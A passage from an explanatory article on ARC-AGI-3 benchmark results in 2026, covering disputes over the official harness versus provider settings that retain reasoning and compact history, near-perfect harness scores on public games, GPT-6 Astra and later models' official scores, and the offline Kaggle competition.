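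The two examples don't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers had not worked from tr87, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. People also struggle with bp35. The Duke harness is apparently the Read-Grep-Bash Agent by Alexis Fox and colleagues, which lets a model search its game logs and analyse them in Python. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 50.2% on the public games, so it helped on many of them.

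Without such help, the models could barely play the semi-private games. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's launch post gave 0.26% for "frontier AI", which matches neither any of these scores nor their average. These scores come from a version of the paper published after the April scoring change, which may explain the difference. Newer models still scored below 0.50% that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays and reasoning records, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

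### OpenAI's objection

GPT-5.6 Sol raised the official record to 7.8% in July 2026. OpenAI found the score puzzlingly low for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the official harness.

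OpenAI's models reason privately before they answer, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames, while people need hundreds of moves to finish a typical public game.

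OpenAI replaced both features with settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past level 1 with the official harness.

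These are OpenAI's own measurements, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that has to rediscover the rules every turn should write more and play worse. Better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average person in the Foundation's study.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored officially. However, the 38.3% came from the public games and the 30.2% from the hidden ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the hidden ones.

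ARC Prize first defended its common setup as the fair way to compare companies. Chollet then accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He continued to rule out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", along with any that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but considered it tolerable as long as the settings and costs were clear. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

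Five weeks later, the Foundation published GPT-6 Astra's results under two setups. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them by what the model keeps between moves. With the **Standard harness**, a model keeps the notes it chose to save. The **Provider Adapter** also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, the two changes OpenAI had asked for.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

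Outside developers were meanwhile building much more elaborate harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program and checks the program's predictions against the results of moves it has already made, revising the program until they match. After that, it can try out plans in the program and save its real actions for moves that are likely to work.

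In ls20, for instance, such a program would track the piece's position and the symbol the player carries, and it would include a rule that a certain object changes the symbol.

Schema scored 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For both figures, Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This can only raise the average, and a person playing a game for the first time gets no such replay.

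NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public games with AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO's main agent writes and tests code and has a persistent memory. A supervisor monitors its progress and can intervene when it stalls. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO finished all 183 public levels and used 12% fewer actions than Han and colleagues' system, VISTA.

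NVIDIA compares the 100% score with a baseline of about 30% for Opus 5 alone and credits the difference to system design. But that 30% matches the model's official score on the harder hidden games, so part of the 70-point difference comes from using different games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its own harness, also running Opus 5, with the same baseline. Fairly estimating what either harness adds would require the model's scores with and without it on the same games.

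Several other systems reached 99% or 100% on the public set in July, one of them at a cost of $400. ARC Prize does not verify these scores. Developers can study the public games for months and adjust a harness until it works on them, even if each run starts with an empty memory. One entrant in the offline competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the entry's place on the hidden-game leaderboard.

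In May 2026 the Foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to play the public games with memory and code. It scored 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912, so a harness with these features was also not enough by itself.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two official scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. It needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. These results were much stronger evidence than the public scores because the Foundation ran the test on games that outside developers could not study.

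The two headline scores used different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize also published both harnesses at matching settings (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
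| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning usually makes a test more expensive, but it made this one cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer calls to the model. Extra reasoning also raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning to recover conclusions it had reached earlier but not written down.

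The Foundation also noticed that Astra turned games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. Schema's designers had built a similar procedure into their harness. The launch paper had predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

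By December, other companies had nearly caught up under the more generous setup. The figures below come from Faisal's report on the Foundation's results of 4 December and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The *Results* page does not name the harness behind Fable's 97.7%. The page's figures for the other two models are their Provider Adapter scores, so this one presumably is too.)

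GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. With the Provider Adapter, less than three points separate the three models, too little to show which learns best. With the Standard harness, they are 31 points apart and Fable leads. Fable may lead because it writes more useful notes. A model trained to rely on its private reasoning may also lose more points without it.

The harness does not explain most of the improvement since the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning and history preserved. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games, also with its reasoning and history preserved. Under the Foundation's minimal setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

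Not every new model did well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55%, though it solved 81.7% of the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### The offline competition

Entrants in the Kaggle competition may design any software they like, including elaborate harnesses, but it must run offline on the fully private games, which rules out commercial models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model came second.

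Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with StochasticGoose, a search that needed hundreds of thousands of moves. Its developer, Dries Smit, explained in an interview with Tim Scarfe how that approach failed once the organisers began scoring efficiency. For 2026 the lab built a system called The Duck around a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. ARC Prize described the version that led the competition on 30 June.

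The Duck turns the state of the game into variables in a running Python session. The model reasons about them, writes and runs code, makes a move and looks at the result. It can view the board as a picture or as text, or use a tool that zooms in on one region. When the conversation gets too long, the system deletes the oldest messages, much as OpenAI complained the official harness did, but the Python session can keep information after the messages are gone.

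Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise. The lab attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. Similarly, the third-placed entry at that stage, "forge" by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but its best run had these features switched off.

The top three teams in June shared $37,500 in milestone prizes, and a second milestone followed on 30 September. Entrants had to publish their code to qualify, so rivals could build on the leading systems before submissions closed in November. No one won the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the separate paper competition for a harness that lets a model search its complete history with code.

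The winning score weakens the Foundation's argument at launch that harnesses fail on unseen games. Tufa Labs designed its system for ARC-AGI-3, but the system still did well on games the lab had never seen. It is still unclear whether the system would learn anything other than ARC-AGI-3 games as efficiently, which was the Foundation's other concern.

### Which score to compare with people

The Standard harness has the advantage of treating every company alike and keeping the model's memory in notes that researchers can read. The Provider Adapter instead preserves what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state". With either setup, a company's servers could in principle add other help that the Foundation cannot see. The launch paper already described whatever happens behind a company's interface as a black box.

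The Provider Adapter is better for comparing models with people, though. Participants in the human study remembered their earlier thinking and did not have to reconstruct their plans from notes after every move. Retained reasoning gives a model a similar kind of memory. Compaction is also a general memory aid and contains no advice about games. Schema and The Duck go further by giving the model code to work with, which the human participants did not have.

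GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is a fair measure of how efficiently the complete product learned these games, and its 70.3% shows how much it depends on memory beyond its own notes. Neither score shows whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. The Foundation's launch policy counts such training as special preparation, just as it does a custom harness.

The launch paper defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human action efficiency, on average, across private games the system has not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter, has met that standard on the semi-private set, but no eligible entry has met it on the fully private set.

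The Foundation has not treated either result as AGI. In April 2026 ARC Prize wrote that AGI did not yet exist and would arrive when a system could learn like a human. In September it refused to call Astra AGI, which fits that standard because small games cover only some of what people can learn.

In December the organisers linked the game results to recent AI work in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They argued that both depend on finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring, and that AI can now work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally. They think AI still lacks the ability to invent. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition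 is Pattern-Matching*, describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as "open-ended innovation".
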